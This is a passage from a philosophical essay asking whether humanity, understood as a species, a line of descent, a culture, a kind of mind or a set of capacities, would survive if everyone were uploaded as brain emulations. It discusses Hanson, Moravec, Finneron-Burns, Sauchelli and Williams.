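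Slater and Clatterbuck conclude that whether a rebuilt mammoth counts as a mammoth can depend on why a biologist is classifying it. Someone studying how mammoths digested grass could treat it as one, while someone tracing the tree of life might not. This may be right about the word "species", but it leaves open whether a line of descent can continue through a gap in which only a record exists. Uploading raises the same question about the shorter gap between the scan and the start of the emulation.

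### What makes something a descendant

A later thing can depend on an earlier one, in the sense that it would have been different if the earlier one had been different, without descending from it. Slater and Clatterbuck point out that two species that evolve together shape each other, though neither descends from the other. And if engineers redesigned elephants from scratch to withstand the cold, using mammoths as inspiration, the animals' coats would depend on what mammoths were like, but the animals would arguably have no mammoth ancestors.

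Requiring some matter to last from ancestor to descendant would be too strict. You probably contain none of the molecules that made up your Bronze Age ancestors. A weaker condition is material overlap, which requires each offspring to begin as part of its parent, as a baby begins with an egg and a sperm. But the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith objects that viruses, which plainly have ancestors, fail even this condition, because a host cell builds the new viruses with its own machinery.

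These cases suggest that descent needs three things. The ancestor must be a cause of the descendant's existence. The descendant must inherit its working organisation, meaning that some structure does the same thing in both because a process copied it from the ancestor. And that process must be able to produce further generations, since otherwise there would be no line. This condition applies to the process, not to each individual, since a childless woman is as much her grandparents' descendant as her sisters who have children.

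| Process | Causal origin | Inherited organisation | Further generations | Material overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | Yes | A genome, half from each parent | Yes | Yes |
| Cloning | Yes | Almost the whole genome of one person | Yes | Yes, through the transferred cell nucleus |
| Scanning | Yes | The brain's wiring, with memories and character, but no genome | Yes, if others can copy or build on the emulation | No |
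| Writing an autobiography | Yes | None | Only further copies of the text | No |

If the schoolteacher writes her life story, the book exists because of her and may contain a lot of true information about her, but it only describes how she thinks. Her emulation makes new decisions using a copy of the wiring that produced her earlier ones. A language model trained on her diary falls somewhere between the two. It processes what it learned from her, but the organisation it uses to do so is not hers.

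Like viral reproduction, scanning therefore meets the three conditions but not the requirement of material overlap. Unlike a biological child, an emulation inherits what its parent has learned, such as French, but not its parent's genes. It also has only one parent. The schoolteacher's emulated daughter descends from the biological daughter, not from the emulated mother, so the emulations begin as 8 billion separate lines. Lines would join only if the emulations made new minds by combining features of several existing ones. In Hanson's forecast, which is quite different from the reference case, about 1,000 people account for most of the emulations at work, and nearly everyone else leaves few or no emulated descendants.

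It is also strange to call an emulation a descendant of the person scanned. If the schoolteacher survives uploading, she and the emulation are the same person, and no one is her own descendant. People in the technology industry sometimes confuse surviving with having descendants. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner where the host, as one guest recalled it, told the guests that they were the last humans who would need to think about having children biologically, since people could upload themselves instead. But someone who survives by uploading has not had a child. If scanning counts as descent, the line of descent continues in either case, through the schoolteacher herself if she survives, or through her emulation as her heir if she does not.

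### Mind children

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec argued that machines would become humanity's "artificial progeny". Humans inherit genes from their parents and culture from everyone around them, and until now culture has needed human brains to carry it. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, he reasoned, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next. He called this a genetic takeover, in which DNA would be "out of a job". Brad Leithauser, in his review *No Loyalty to DNA*, thought that Moravec was in effect asking for life to be divided into organic and inorganic empires, a rank above the plant and animal kingdoms.

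Moravec was writing about robots of every origin, including emulations, but an example in his later essay suits emulations especially well. When engineers switched from stone bridges to iron ones, they kept the arch. He thought a species that controlled its own future could likewise change its material and keep its form, which no species has done by ordinary evolution. But he also expected such beings to propagate less by reproducing than by continually rebuilding themselves. They might keep only a rarely altered "constitution" of basic principles, which would serve as their DNA. A line of descent in the usual sense would then have fewer and fewer generations, though each version would still pass something on to the next.

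In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson writes that future human-level AIs will be "literally our descendants". He redefines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of them code for their behaviour and that of their descendants. He argues that most human genes in this sense have been in culture for at least ten thousand years. In his view, we are now giving AIs our tendencies towards laughter, friendship, law and music, which they will pass on to the AIs they build. He concludes that AIs will carry our genes, and that natural selection gives us no reason to fight them merely because they are strange.

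*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a reply on a blog about cultural evolution, objects that this confuses separate kinds of inheritance. People carry several lineages at once, including DNA, culture and gut bacteria, each with its own generations. Machines would continue the cultural lineage while the DNA lineage ended. The reply adds that, on Hanson's definition, even the gut bacteria we excrete would be our descendants.

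The objection succeeds against Hanson's definition. The definition is also circular, because it uses "descendants" to define the genes that are supposed to show who our descendants are, and it is far too broad. The schoolteacher has passed on habits and opinions to hundreds of pupils, and none of them is her descendant. But the case for counting emulations as descendants doesn't need the definition. Her pupils added a few things from her to minds of their own, whereas her emulation inherits the organisation of an entire mind. The blog does show that "line of descent" is incomplete until we say what descends. In the reference case, the human genetic line ends, but a line of minds may continue.

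Bryan Caplan, also an economist, complained on Econlib that he and almost everyone else use "descendants" to mean biological humans. They do, but until now people have had no other kind of descendant. A week later he wrote that the extinction of mankind would be the worst thing that ever happened, however many emulations lived on. Hanson replied on Econlib that this made sense only if moral value belonged to creatures with many oxygen atoms. He has a point about moral value, but it has no bearing on descent, because a silicon creature from another galaxy might matter as much as we do without being related to us.

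Caplan's complaint may rest on the thought that an emulation is a product rather than an offspring. A manufacturer makes a product to a design, for a purpose, and owns it, whereas parents start something that then develops by itself. But nobody designs an emulation of the schoolteacher. Engineers copy a brain that they may understand very poorly, and Hanson expects them to be able to make only small adjustments to it. Technical help doesn't turn offspring into products either. Slater and Clatterbuck note that gorillas conceived by in vitro fertilisation are still gorillas, and that certain dog breeds can have fertile puppies together only if people assist. Ownership also fails as a test, because children owned by slaveholders were still descendants of their own parents.

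Others answer the objection by pointing to obligations. According to MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that our moral relation to the robots we create will be closer to that of parents and children than to that of strangers. He may be right, but parents owe as much to an adopted child, who is not their descendant.

The objection has more force against the minds that come after the first 8 billion. If the emulations make a new mind by copying and combining parts of their own, it descends from humans through them. If engineers design one from scratch and raise it on our books and songs, it inherits human culture but not the organisation of any human mind, and its relation to humanity is roughly that of the redesigned elephants to mammoths. The reference case specifies only that the emulations raise new minds, not how those minds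 are made. If all of them were designed from scratch, the line of descent would last only as long as the original emulations and their copies, even if nobody in their civilisation noticed a break.

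## Humanity as a culture, a kind of mind or a set of capacities

If the emulations designed all their later minds from scratch, the human line of descent would eventually end. But the new minds might still speak our languages, keep our holidays and think much as we do, and someone who identifies humanity with any of these could say that it had survived. The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) focuses on preventing human extinction because people may find it easier to agree about survival than about what benefits humanity. But it leaves open whether humanity would be extinct if human emulations survived and biological humans did not.

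Besides a species or a line of descent, "humanity" can mean a culture, a kind of mind or a set of capacities.

### What one generation hands to the next

The Cultural Evolution Society's *About cultural evolution* defines culture as everything people learn from one another and pass down by means other than genes, including customs, languages, institutions and skills. For example, a girl with Peruvian ancestors who is born in Lima and adopted as a baby in Oslo grows up speaking Norwegian. If humanity is a culture, it survives as long as each generation keeps learning from the one before.

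The philosopher Johann Frick describes a future in which humans exist as separate generations, one after another, and no generation knows that an earlier one existed. He writes that the species survives in this case, "but a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". He does not say exactly what is lost, but the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’* (2024), suggests that it includes people's knowledge of those who came before them and their connections to those who will come after.

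Suppose that machines thaw a batch of frozen embryos each time the last adult dies, and feed the children until they can look after themselves. No books or ruins remain. The children descend from us and could have interbred with us, so humanity survives in both biological senses. They would presumably invent a language and songs. But these would die with them and the next batch would start from nothing, so there would be a series of short human cultures rather than a continuous one.

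The reference case is nearly the reverse, because it removes the bodies and keeps the culture. Ordinary generations forget much of what their grandparents could do, whereas uploading would transfer almost everything at once. Every living language would still have all its speakers, and every violin maker would remember how to choose the wood. A few skills, such as midwifery, would lose their purpose. Later survival would depend on which traditions the emulations taught to new minds. If they taught only one language and one set of customs, most human cultures would end, and saying simply that human culture had survived would be misleading. Højme (2019), in *Whose Survival?*, makes a related complaint that transhumanists' professed concern for all of humanity is at odds with the practical implications of a universal notion of humanity.

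Cultures also change. A Bronze Age farmer and a modern tax accountant share almost no beliefs or skills, though an unbroken chain of teaching connects them. Anyone who thinks humanity is a culture should probably require only such a chain, just as psychological theorists require only a chain of memories, because otherwise the farmer's humanity ended long ago. But then the emulations' culture could drift until we would recognise nothing in it, and humanity would still have survived.

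A more serious problem is that anyone can take up a culture. Suppose a plague kills every human being, and visitors from another star find our archives. They learn our languages, put on our plays, add to our mathematics and teach their children to do the same. Human culture has survived, but most of us would say that humanity had died out. Similarly, other peoples kept using Roman law and Latin long after the western empire fell, without becoming Romans.

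Some people might care more about the culture than about who continues it. Jonathan Knutzen has argued that certain further cultural developments would make human history more "collectively meaningful", and that premature extinction would prevent this. The visitors probably could not provide this meaning on our behalf, just as a stranger who finished your novel would not make your life more meaningful. In *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, Masny (2025) argues that if the comparison with a single life holds, our reasons to prevent extinction differ substantially from the ones Knutzen gives.

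### Minds like ours

Humanity could instead be a kind of mind, or a pattern, which exists wherever there are minds relevantly like ours. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, imagines a far future with no human organisms but billions upon billions of emulated minds running on computers. These minds derive from scans of *Homo sapiens* made in the distant past, and each has a psychology and a virtual body much like ours. Mogensen asks whether these people aren't human in some meaningful sense. He notes that many of us would value this future very differently from extinction as we usually picture it, and takes this as a sign that a biological species may be the wrong thing to focus on.

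He thinks that what we should focus on depends on why we care about the survival of humanity. People who want to conserve valuable things that already exist will naturally count future beings as human if those beings resemble existing people in mind and body, and will exclude descendants who have become radically alien. The emulations in the reference case have minds as much like ours as any copies could be, at least when they start running, but the scenario does not specify their bodies. An emulated schoolteacher who can walk her dog along a virtual beach resembles the woman who went to the clinic more than one who can only type does.

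It is hard to say which similarities to us matter. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, propose making successors out of silicon if the Earth became uninhabitable for carbon-based life. They think uploading is too difficult, so they would instead give an AI system the behavioural dispositions typical of human beings and as much knowledge as possible. Such successors might behave just as we do. Whether they would have our kind of mind depends on whether matching our behaviour is enough or the processes behind it must match too. This is also the difference between a simulation and an emulation, which reproduces the processes as well as the behaviour.

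There may also be no fixed set of human traits, since evolution can remove any of them. Hull argues in *On Human Nature* that if everyone alive today shares some trait, that is largely an evolutionary accident. A defender of the kind-of-mind view therefore has to define humanity by a typical range of traits, which excludes newborns and some people with severe brain damage. This range is a bad test of who is human, but it may be good enough for deciding whether humanity still exists, since that requires only that plenty of minds fall within it.

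If humanity is simply a kind of mind, it could survive in minds that have no connection to us, which is very hard to believe. Suppose engineers in another galaxy, who have never heard of Earth, build a million minds for their own purposes, and by chance these minds are exactly like ours. A year later, an asteroid kills everyone on Earth. On this view, humanity has survived, and nobody on Earth needed to worry about the asteroid on humanity's behalf. The new minds are like the second toy rabbit, except that nobody was trying to copy us.

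Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, makes a similar judgement about aliens who are not copies of us. She argues that the end of life on Earth would be an existential catastrophe even if an unrelated civilisation existed elsewhere in the universe, because the same amount of value would be lost whatever else the universe contains. The case of the chance minds suggests another reason, that such minds have nothing to do with us.

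The simplest repair is to require that the later minds be like ours *because* ours were that way. Emulations meet this condition, and so would Lavazza and Vilaça's successors, whose makers would model them on people, but minds that resemble ours by chance don't. *Eigenism* (2026), which proposes an ethics shared by humans and AIs, treats continuation similarly, as a matter of degree that depends on how much of a mind's organised pattern survives and can be faithfully carried forward. With this condition added, humanity is no longer purely a kind, because belonging to it depends partly on history, as belonging to a line of descent does. The condition is looser than descent, though, since engineers can model a mind on ours without copying the organisation of anyone's brain.

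### Changes we could endorse

Mogensen's other criterion is meant for people who care less about likeness than about the values that will govern the future. He has no doubt that our present values are badly mistaken in various ways, but starting from them might still offer the best chance of a good future, since the alternatives are the indifference of nature and the values of some species that replaces us. On this view, our successors may become as strange as they like, "provided that they become alien for the right reasons". They count as human if each change leading from us to them, and especially each change in values, could be endorsed.

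Suppose the emulated schoolteacher regrets her impatience with slow pupils and adjusts herself to be more patient. Her successors lose interest in punishing anybody. Their own successors, after long argument, come to care as much about insects as about people. By this criterion they may all be human, even though the last of them would seem strange to us. They might not be human if a computer virus had rewritten everyone's values overnight, with the same result. The chance minds in the other galaxy also fail the criterion, because no series of changes leads from us to them.

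The criterion needs an account of what endorsement involves. If people must approve of a change before it happens, their prejudices can block improvements they cannot yet appreciate. If approval afterwards is enough, brainwashing passes, because its victims approve of it. Mogensen writes of "normative constraints", which suggests that a change must deserve approval, whether or not anyone gives it. Gradual change raises another problem, because each generation might reasonably accept the next one's slightly different values while the first would be horrified by the last. It is unclear whether that horror should count against the accumulated changes or only shows how little the first generation understood.

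In the reference case, this criterion makes it matter whether people went to the clinics willingly, which the other meanings ignore. Scanning doesn't change anyone's values, so uploading passes easily if only changes in values matter. But if soldiers dragged people to the clinics, those people could hardly endorse the move from bodies to computers.

### Human capacities without humans

Very different minds can have the same capacities. A creature that lived under ice and sensed the world through electric fields might still prove theorems, keep promises and compose something like music. Frick's list of what is special about humanity includes complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and a sense of history. If humanity consists in such capacities, it could in principle continue in any beings that have them. Finneron-Burns reads Bostrom and the philosopher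 Toby Ord as using the word "humanity" in broadly this sense. Greaves picks out intelligence and sentience, and holds that if beings with both replaced us as the dominant species on Earth, it need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view.

The capacities view needs a causal condition even more than the kind-of-mind view does. Without one, humanity would count as surviving as long as a civilisation of reasoning, music-loving creatures existed anywhere in the universe.

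Finneron-Burns uses three cases in which some humans survive to develop her account of humanity as a set of capacities. She begins with the dictionary definition, on which humanity is all living human beings and ends when the last of them dies. In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but cannot rebuild the population. In the Stupid Virus, a worldwide infection removes everyone's ability to reason. Its victims are still *Homo sapiens*, but they can no longer use complex language, make art or discover anything. In Hell on Earth, every human being leads a wretched life, for instance under a totalitarian world government. The dictionary definition implies that humanity survives in all three cases, and Finneron-Burns thinks this is wrong.

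Finneron-Burns doubts that people who worry about extinction would feel better to hear that a few happy survivors remained in Last Man Standing. A total utilitarian, who judges outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, would at least prefer those few good lives to none. She also compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the old ones and has no exact minimum size. Two trees are not a forest, so her verdict has some plausibility. But it seems at least as natural to say that humanity is still alive and has no hope of recovery.

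The Stupid Virus is more convincing. Finneron-Burns cites Parfit's description of people who care most about the sciences, the arts and moral progress. She argues that for them the virus should be no better than extinction, because it takes away everything they wanted to preserve. People with no such theory may also hesitate to call what is left "humanity".

Hell on Earth is the weakest of the three. If the world government fell and life improved, historians would write that humanity had been freed, not that it had come back from extinction. Finneron-Burns is unsure whether Frick means that flourishing is part of what humanity *is* or that it is what gives humanity its value. His wording suggests the latter, because he says we have reason to ensure, "not that humanity grimly soldiers on", but that it survives and flourishes. Humanity could not grimly soldier on if it ended as soon as people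 stopped flourishing.

We could also describe all three cases without deciding whether humanity has ended. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes biological survival, the capacity to maintain a civilisation, and meaningful human agency, any of which could be lost while another remained. In these terms, the victims of the Stupid Virus have survived biologically but lost both their agency and their capacity to maintain a civilisation.

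Finneron-Burns thinks the cases suggest that by "humanity" people may mean human achievements, abilities and flourishing. She points out that humanity in this sense could continue without humans. If we all uploaded our minds, or AI became conscious, the machines could have emotions and a culture and go on making scientific discoveries. They wouldn't fall ill and, having no nerves, wouldn't feel physical pain, although they might still grieve. They might need to work so little that they had plenty of time for "robot games and leisure". Anyone who opposes extinction only because it would prevent good lives or great achievements has to explain what is wrong with this future. She notes that Derek Shiller argued in 2017 that we should bring about our own extinction to free resources for artificial minds, which would live much better lives than we do.

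Finneron-Burns suspects that many people would doubt this conclusion and say that intelligence, culture and flourishing matter when human beings have them. She therefore defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", all of which are necessary. By this definition, humanity ends in her three cases although human bodies remain, and in the reference case because there are none, even if the emulations can do everything we can.

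She also holds that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. Her definition doesn't establish this, because it only determines whether the emulations count as "humanity", not whether a world with them is better than an empty one. If reason, culture and flourishing are much of what makes humanity valuable, as she believes, then a world that kept them but lost the bodies would seem to keep much of that value.

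### Why bodies might matter

Finneron-Burns accepts that she needs to explain why human bodies matter apart from what people can do with them. She relies on Bernard Williams's distinction between mattering to the universe and mattering to us. Whether humans or robots write symphonies may matter to us because we feel a kinship with other humans, even though it makes no difference to the universe.

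Sauchelli finds this unpersuasive, even as part of a definition meant to capture what we value. He asks why the kinship *should* matter to us. Without a strong enough motivation, he argues, it cannot properly guide rational decisions, such as choices of policy. His worry is reasonable, since people have also felt kinship with members of their own race and based terrible policies on it.

Williams's essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006) suggests a reply. He argues that nothing is important or unimportant from the universe's point of view, because the universe has no point of view. We can favour human beings because they are more important to us than other creatures, without claiming that they are more important in any absolute sense. When we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help without asking how clever they are. Critics say that being human is not in itself a reason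 to favour someone, but that properties such as rationality and self-awareness are. Williams asks why those properties count as reasons if being human does not. If they count because we care about them, we care about human beings as well. If they count because a universe containing them is better, the critic is relying on the absolute importance that Williams rejects.

So a defender of Finneron-Burns can say that Sauchelli's demand, if it is fair, applies to everything on the list, since we cannot justify our love of science and music from a standpoint outside our own either.

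Williams also answers the comparison with racism. Racists who had to defend themselves fell back on further claims, such as that black people were less intelligent, and these claims were false. "It's a human being" works as a reason without any such support. To bring out the loyalty behind this reason, he imagines benevolent aliens who are better than we are at running peaceful societies. They arrive and offer to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our culture. Humans who resisted them would appeal to loyalty to their species. Williams thinks we already have this ethical idea and seldom need to spell it out, because no other creature we know can appeal to a loyalty of its own.

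The reply works against anyone who demands a justification that doesn't depend on a human point of view, but Sauchelli asks only for a reason strong enough to guide policy. Williams accepts that people can argue about whether a particular loyalty is a good one, so Finneron-Burns still has to explain why this one is.

It is also unclear that loyalty to our own kind would exclude emulations. Williams uses "human being" to mean an animal of our species, which favours her reading, but the aliens in his example are strangers. The schoolteacher's emulation remembers her wedding and knows which of her pupils were afraid of dogs. Her husband, if he were still biological, would surely feel more kinship with her than with a biological human he had never met. If things can matter to us without further justification, the emulation can matter to him in that way.

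Another of Sauchelli's examples is a problem for the requirement of a human body. The environment deteriorates so suddenly that people can stay alive only by replacing everything except the upper parts of their brains with non-biological material. Later they may return to biological bodies. He uses the example against a form of animalism, but Finneron-Burns's definition also seems to imply that humanity goes extinct and then returns. It would be more natural to say that humanity had survived an emergency. She could answer that part of a living brain is enough of a human body, but the less of the body she requires, the harder it is to explain why losing the last piece would end humanity.

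Her definition in effect combines the first and last meanings in the table, so under it humanity survives only if it survives in both senses.

| Meaning of "humanity" | Does it survive the reference case? | What could change the answer later | A hard case for this meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species: a population of *Homo sapiens* | No | The emulations might rebuild people from stored genomes, which on some views would bring the species back | Our descendants gradually evolve into a new species |
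| Line of descent: an unbroken chain of ancestors and descendants | Yes, if scanning counts as descent | The line would end if engineers designed all new minds from scratch and the original emulations and their copies died out | Frick's generations, who descend from us but know nothing of us |
| Culture: what each generation learns from the one before | Yes | New minds might stop learning from older ones | Alien visitors who adopt our culture after we have died |
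| Kind of mind: minds relevantly like ours | Yes, at least at first, though if our kind of mind is conscious then the emulations must be too | The emulations might change until their minds were no longer like ours | Minds exactly like ours that aliens build by chance |
| Capacities: reason, moral agency, art, science and, on some accounts, flourishing | Yes, if the emulations really have these capacities | They might lose the ability to reason or, if flourishing is required, become wretched | Unrelated aliens who have the same capacities |

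## When one kind of survival occurs without the other

On four of the five meanings of "humanity", humanity can survive the reference case whether or not the schoolteacher does. Ordinary history offers a precedent, since humanity has already outlived everyone who was alive in 1850. One can argue from this that humanity could also survive uploading even if the people who were uploaded did not.

1. Everyone who was alive in 1850 is dead.
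2. Humanity is not extinct.
3. So humanity can outlast every individual who belongs to it at a given time.
4. Emulations stand to us as later generations stand to earlier ones.
5. So humanity can survive the reference case even if uploading kills everyone.

Nobody disputes the first two premises. The longest life on record lasted 122 years, and anyone alive in 1850 would now be at least 175. The third step also makes the undisputed assumption that today's humanity is the same one that existed in 1850, rather than a later replacement.

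Even people who dislike this way of thinking about death seem to accept the third step. *Life Extension*, an essay for a group that campaigns for longer lives, objects that humanity is not a football club, and that it is wrong not to care who dies as long as someone else will play for the team. This objection assumes that humanity can continue without the people who are alive now.

The argument therefore depends on the fourth premise. This premise applies only if uploading kills people, because if the schoolteacher survives, she and her emulation are one person and belong to the same generation. The premise must mean that emulations resemble later generations in the respects that allow humanity to continue, not in every respect.

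Hanson supports something like this premise by describing emulations as no stranger to us than we would seem to our own ancestors. In *On Disowning Descendants*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he considers parents who want to disown a child for refusing to fight in a war or for working for a cigarette manufacturer. He says they should first ask whether the child has rejected one of their core values or only an opinion they once picked up. He wants us to be as careful about disowning descendants whose lives may differ from ours as much as ours differ from farmers' lives. Caplan objects on Econlib that Hanson exaggerates how much humans have changed over time.

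Their disagreement hardly affects the reference case. Its emulations start out with the minds of people alive now, so they would probably seem less strange to us than our great-grandchildren. Likeness also isn't enough to make someone part of a later generation, as the case of the minds aliens built by chance showed. How the emulations come from us matters more, and it differs from how children come from their parents in at least three ways.

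### Overlap, upbringing and killing

In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume contrasts human generations, which overlap, with those of silkworms and butterflies, which are replaced all at once. If human generations were replaced this way, he writes, each could set up its own government without regard to its ancestors' laws. But because people die and are born every hour, newcomers have to fit into existing institutions. One might worry that emulations would be like the butterflies, a new population that owes nothing to the old one.

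But the emulations do overlap with us. One that starts in the first week spends nearly ten years alongside biological humans, and the last one joins a society that nearly 8 billion others already run. Even if the clinics scanned everyone in one night and started all the emulations in the morning, Hume's worry would not apply. Overlap matters in his argument because it passes on laws and habits, and scanning passes on all of them. The emulations would remember who the prime minister was and how much tax they owed. Only files would exist during that night, whereas silkworm eggs are alive all winter. This might trouble someone who thinks that a line of descent cannot pass through a record, but the slower schedule has the same gap between each person's scan and the start of their emulation.

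Children are also born and raised, while the emulation of an adult starts with adult skills, such as knowing how to drive. Birth can't be essential, since a child who developed in an artificial womb would belong to the next generation as much as anyone else. Upbringing is more important, because it is how parents and teachers pass on a language and a sense of right and wrong. But the emulated schoolteacher has the results of an upbringing. She looks both ways before crossing a virtual road because the woman she was copied from was taught to do so as a child. Roughly a quarter of the 8 billion are under fifteen, and the emulated adults will have to finish raising them.

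If uploading kills, the first emulations are new people, but they still lack something that children have. A child can listen to her parents and decide that they are wrong, whereas these emulations mistake themselves for the old people and remember growing up in houses where they have never been. It would be very odd for a whole generation to be wrong about this, but the mistake does not seem to end humanity, since a nation could survive even if all its citizens had false beliefs about their ancestry. The minds that the emulations later raise need not make the same mistake, because they can grow up without memories of having been somebody else.

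Nobody has to kill a parent to make a child, but if the pessimists are right, the clinics kill one person for each emulation. This difference is the hardest to accept. It matters greatly to whether anyone should build the clinics, but less to whether humanity survives. Some species of the spider genus *Stegodyphus* continue from one generation to the next even though the young eat their mother alive.

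Suppose the clinics scanned people only after they had died of something else, and people had stopped having biological children. After a century or so, only emulations would be left, and the clinics would have killed no one. If humanity survives in this case, it seems that it should also survive in the faster one, because the same process produces the same sort of emulation in both. Someone who thinks that humanity survives only through changes we could endorse might disagree, because nobody should endorse killing 8 billion people. On the other meanings of humanity's survival, humanity would survive the killing, though the killing would still be terrible.

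A better objection to the fourth premise is that all later generations so far have had human bodies. A commenter on Econlib asked why replacing brain cells with chips that do the same work and produce the same experiences should be different from giving everyone better artificial arms and legs, which would horrify nobody. It is different if humanity is a species, because people with artificial legs can still have children together and emulations can't. The argument therefore fails on that meaning and on Finneron-Burns's definition, which requires human bodies. It succeeds if humanity is a culture, a kind of mind or a set of capacities, and also if it is a line of descent and scanning counts as descent. The first three steps hold on every meaning, since humanity has survived since 1850 in all of them.

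### Four outcomes

The argument concerns only one way in which one kind of survival can occur without the other. The table gives an example of each of the four possible outcomes.

| | Humanity survives | Humanity does not survive |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals survive | The emulations are the people who went to the clinics, and they continue human culture and raise new minds | The emulations are the people who went to the clinics, but each lives alone, makes no new minds and shares no culture |
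| Individuals do not survive | Scanning kills everyone and the emulations carry on; or everyone survives uploading, but somebody deletes the first generation after it has raised successors | The computers run, but none of the emulations is conscious |

The reference case could go in any of the four cells, depending on which theories we combine. Someone may think that people survive through psychological continuity, whatever its cause. If she also thinks that humanity is a culture, she will say that both the people and humanity survive. If she thinks that humanity is the species *Homo sapiens*, she has to say that all 8 billion people have outlived their own species. An animalist will say that everyone died, and that humanity survived if it is a culture but not if it is a species.

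The deletion case doesn't depend on whether scanning kills. Suppose the emulations are the original people. They live for two centuries and raise billions of new minds, and then a saboteur erases every first-generation emulation and all their backups. The schoolteacher is then dead even on the theories most favourable to uploading. The minds she helped to raise lived alongside her, learned from her and did not need her death to exist, so none of the differences between emulations and ordinary children applies to them. If humanity had survived until then, its position after the deletion would be much like ours after the deaths of everyone alive in 1850.

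Whether humanity survives in this case still depends on what "humanity" means. If it means a culture, humanity survives if the new minds learned that culture. If it means a line of descent, humanity survives unless engineers designed all the new minds from scratch. If it means a species, the deletion makes no difference, because humanity ended two centuries earlier. Someone who uses the species meaning needs other examples of humanity surviving when existing people do not. Ordinary history is one, and rebuilding people from stored genomes would be another if a species can return after dying out.

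Cases in which only the individuals survive are harder to find. *Humanity and Individuals in Life Extension* argues that preserving individual lives automatically preserves the species, because the species exists for as long as there are humans. This is true of biological humans, since someone who takes a pill and lives to 300 is still a member of *Homo sapiens*. It fails for uploading if psychological theories of personal identity are right, because a person can then stop being a human organism and still exist.

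Those who don't take humanity to be a species need a case like the one in the table. Each emulation lives in a private virtual world that has mountains and weather but no other people. Culture passes from one person to another, so it has ended here, although 8 billion people remember it. The schoolteacher still knows all her songs but will never teach them to anyone. Her mind is still human, at least until solitude changes it, so humanity as a kind of mind survives. She also keeps most of the capacities on Frick's list. She could go on proving theorems, for example, but she has nobody to make promises to.

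Humanity also survives as a line of descent. A family hasn't died out while its last member is alive, even if that member is childless, and if the emulations are the original people, they are the last members of the human line. In this sense, the essay on life extension is right, and individuals can't survive unless humanity does.

Finneron-Burns does not discuss the solitary emulations, but two of her points bear on them. The first is that if humanity is all human beings, then groups living independently on different planets would together make up one humanity. By the same reasoning, so would 8 billion solitary emulations, provided emulations count as human beings. She also contrasts humanity with the Great Sphinx of Giza, which we can preserve without making more sphinxes. Humans die, so preserving humanity means making more of them. But emulations need not die, and if these never did,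 humanity could be preserved much as the Sphinx is, without making more people. It seems more natural to say that the people have survived and humanity has not, but only if we think of humanity as something that people do together.

Existing people could also survive while humanity ended in the remaining senses. Suppose everyone alters their own mind slightly each year until, after ten thousand years, none of these minds is anything like ours. Each person's chain of memory and character could still be unbroken, so a psychological theorist could say that everyone had survived although humanity, as a kind of mind, had not. On the capacities view, the virus that removes people's ability to reason would end humanity, but an animalist would count all its victims as survivors.

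If the emulations aren't conscious, then presumably neither the individuals nor humanity has survived, unless humanity is a culture or a line of descent that could continue without experience. In a less disputed example, neither survives because a fire destroys every computer and file the day after the last scan, before the emulations have raised anyone.

### Humanity as "us"

These cases assume that the two questions can have different answers, but Sauchelli seems to rule this out by assuming that, in the debate over whether AI could end humanity, "humanity", "we" and "us" all refer to the same things, whatever those turn out to be. His reason is that we care about humanity's survival at least partly because it is *our* survival. A theory of what we are would then answer both questions. Uploading would end both us and humanity if we are organisms, and preserve both if we are minds that a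 computer can run.

Sauchelli thinks that writers on existential risk need an account of "us" that is broad enough to include our evolutionary descendants and narrow enough to exclude dangerous AI systems. He defines a property, H, that belongs to members of *Homo sapiens* and to biological organisms of any other kind that are properly related to *Homo sapiens*. Being properly related involves ancestry, but it can also involve continuing our culture. On this account, the possible victims of an existential risk to us are all the beings that have H or will have it.

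Uploading is a problem for this definition. The schoolteacher has H, but her emulation doesn't, because it isn't an organism. On most psychological theories, H is a contingent property of hers, meaning that she could lose it and still exist. On these theories, we could still exist in a future in which nothing has H. Sauchelli concludes that transhumanists can't consistently believe that they could survive without H and also define existential risk in terms of H.

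Some psychological theorists believe that, given the laws of nature, only a biological nervous system can produce the mental states that make us who we are. Sauchelli offers them a modified property, H*, which includes having such a nervous system. They would then deny that anyone survives uploading. Animalists could instead accept what he calls H-animalism, the view that to be one of us is to be a living organism of any species properly related to *Homo sapiens*. The species might also have to keep traits such as walking upright, using tools and learning from others. On this view, we could evolve into a new species but not move to a computer. Sauchelli is unsure whether the view is plausible, because a property defined by an open-ended list of alternatives may not be able to determine our nature.

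He doesn't argue for any theory of what we are, though he makes a good case that people who warn about the end of humanity should explain what would have to end. But assuming that "humanity" means "us" doesn't make the two questions the same, because "us" can mean the particular people alive now or all beings of our sort.

In a footnote, Sauchelli treats "us" as a mereological sum, an object that consists of its parts, here you, me and everyone else. If the parts are the people alive today, humanity will end when the last of us dies, even if we leave descendants. He can't intend this, since he counts beings who *will* have H among the possible victims. So "us" has to cover everything of our sort, including people who don't exist yet. A theory of our nature then determines what belongs to humanity and what each member needs in order to survive, but it does not follow that humanity survives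 only if its present members do. Similarly, a theory of oaks might determine what an oak is and when a particular oak has died, but there could still be oaks after every oak alive today had died, as long as someone had planted acorns.

Two theories that Sauchelli discusses illustrate the difference. If our survival depends on continuous memory, he suggests, we should count any event that breaks everyone's chains of memory at once as an existential risk. On this theory, the 8 billion people now alive would all cease to exist. But their bodies and the libraries would remain, and the bodies would learn to read again and have children, so it would be very strange to say that humanity had gone extinct. The other theory is a version of animalism that drops the requirement that we be living, so a corpse may still count as one of us. If a plague killed everyone overnight, the 8 billion of us would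 still exist in the morning as corpses, but humanity would surely be extinct.

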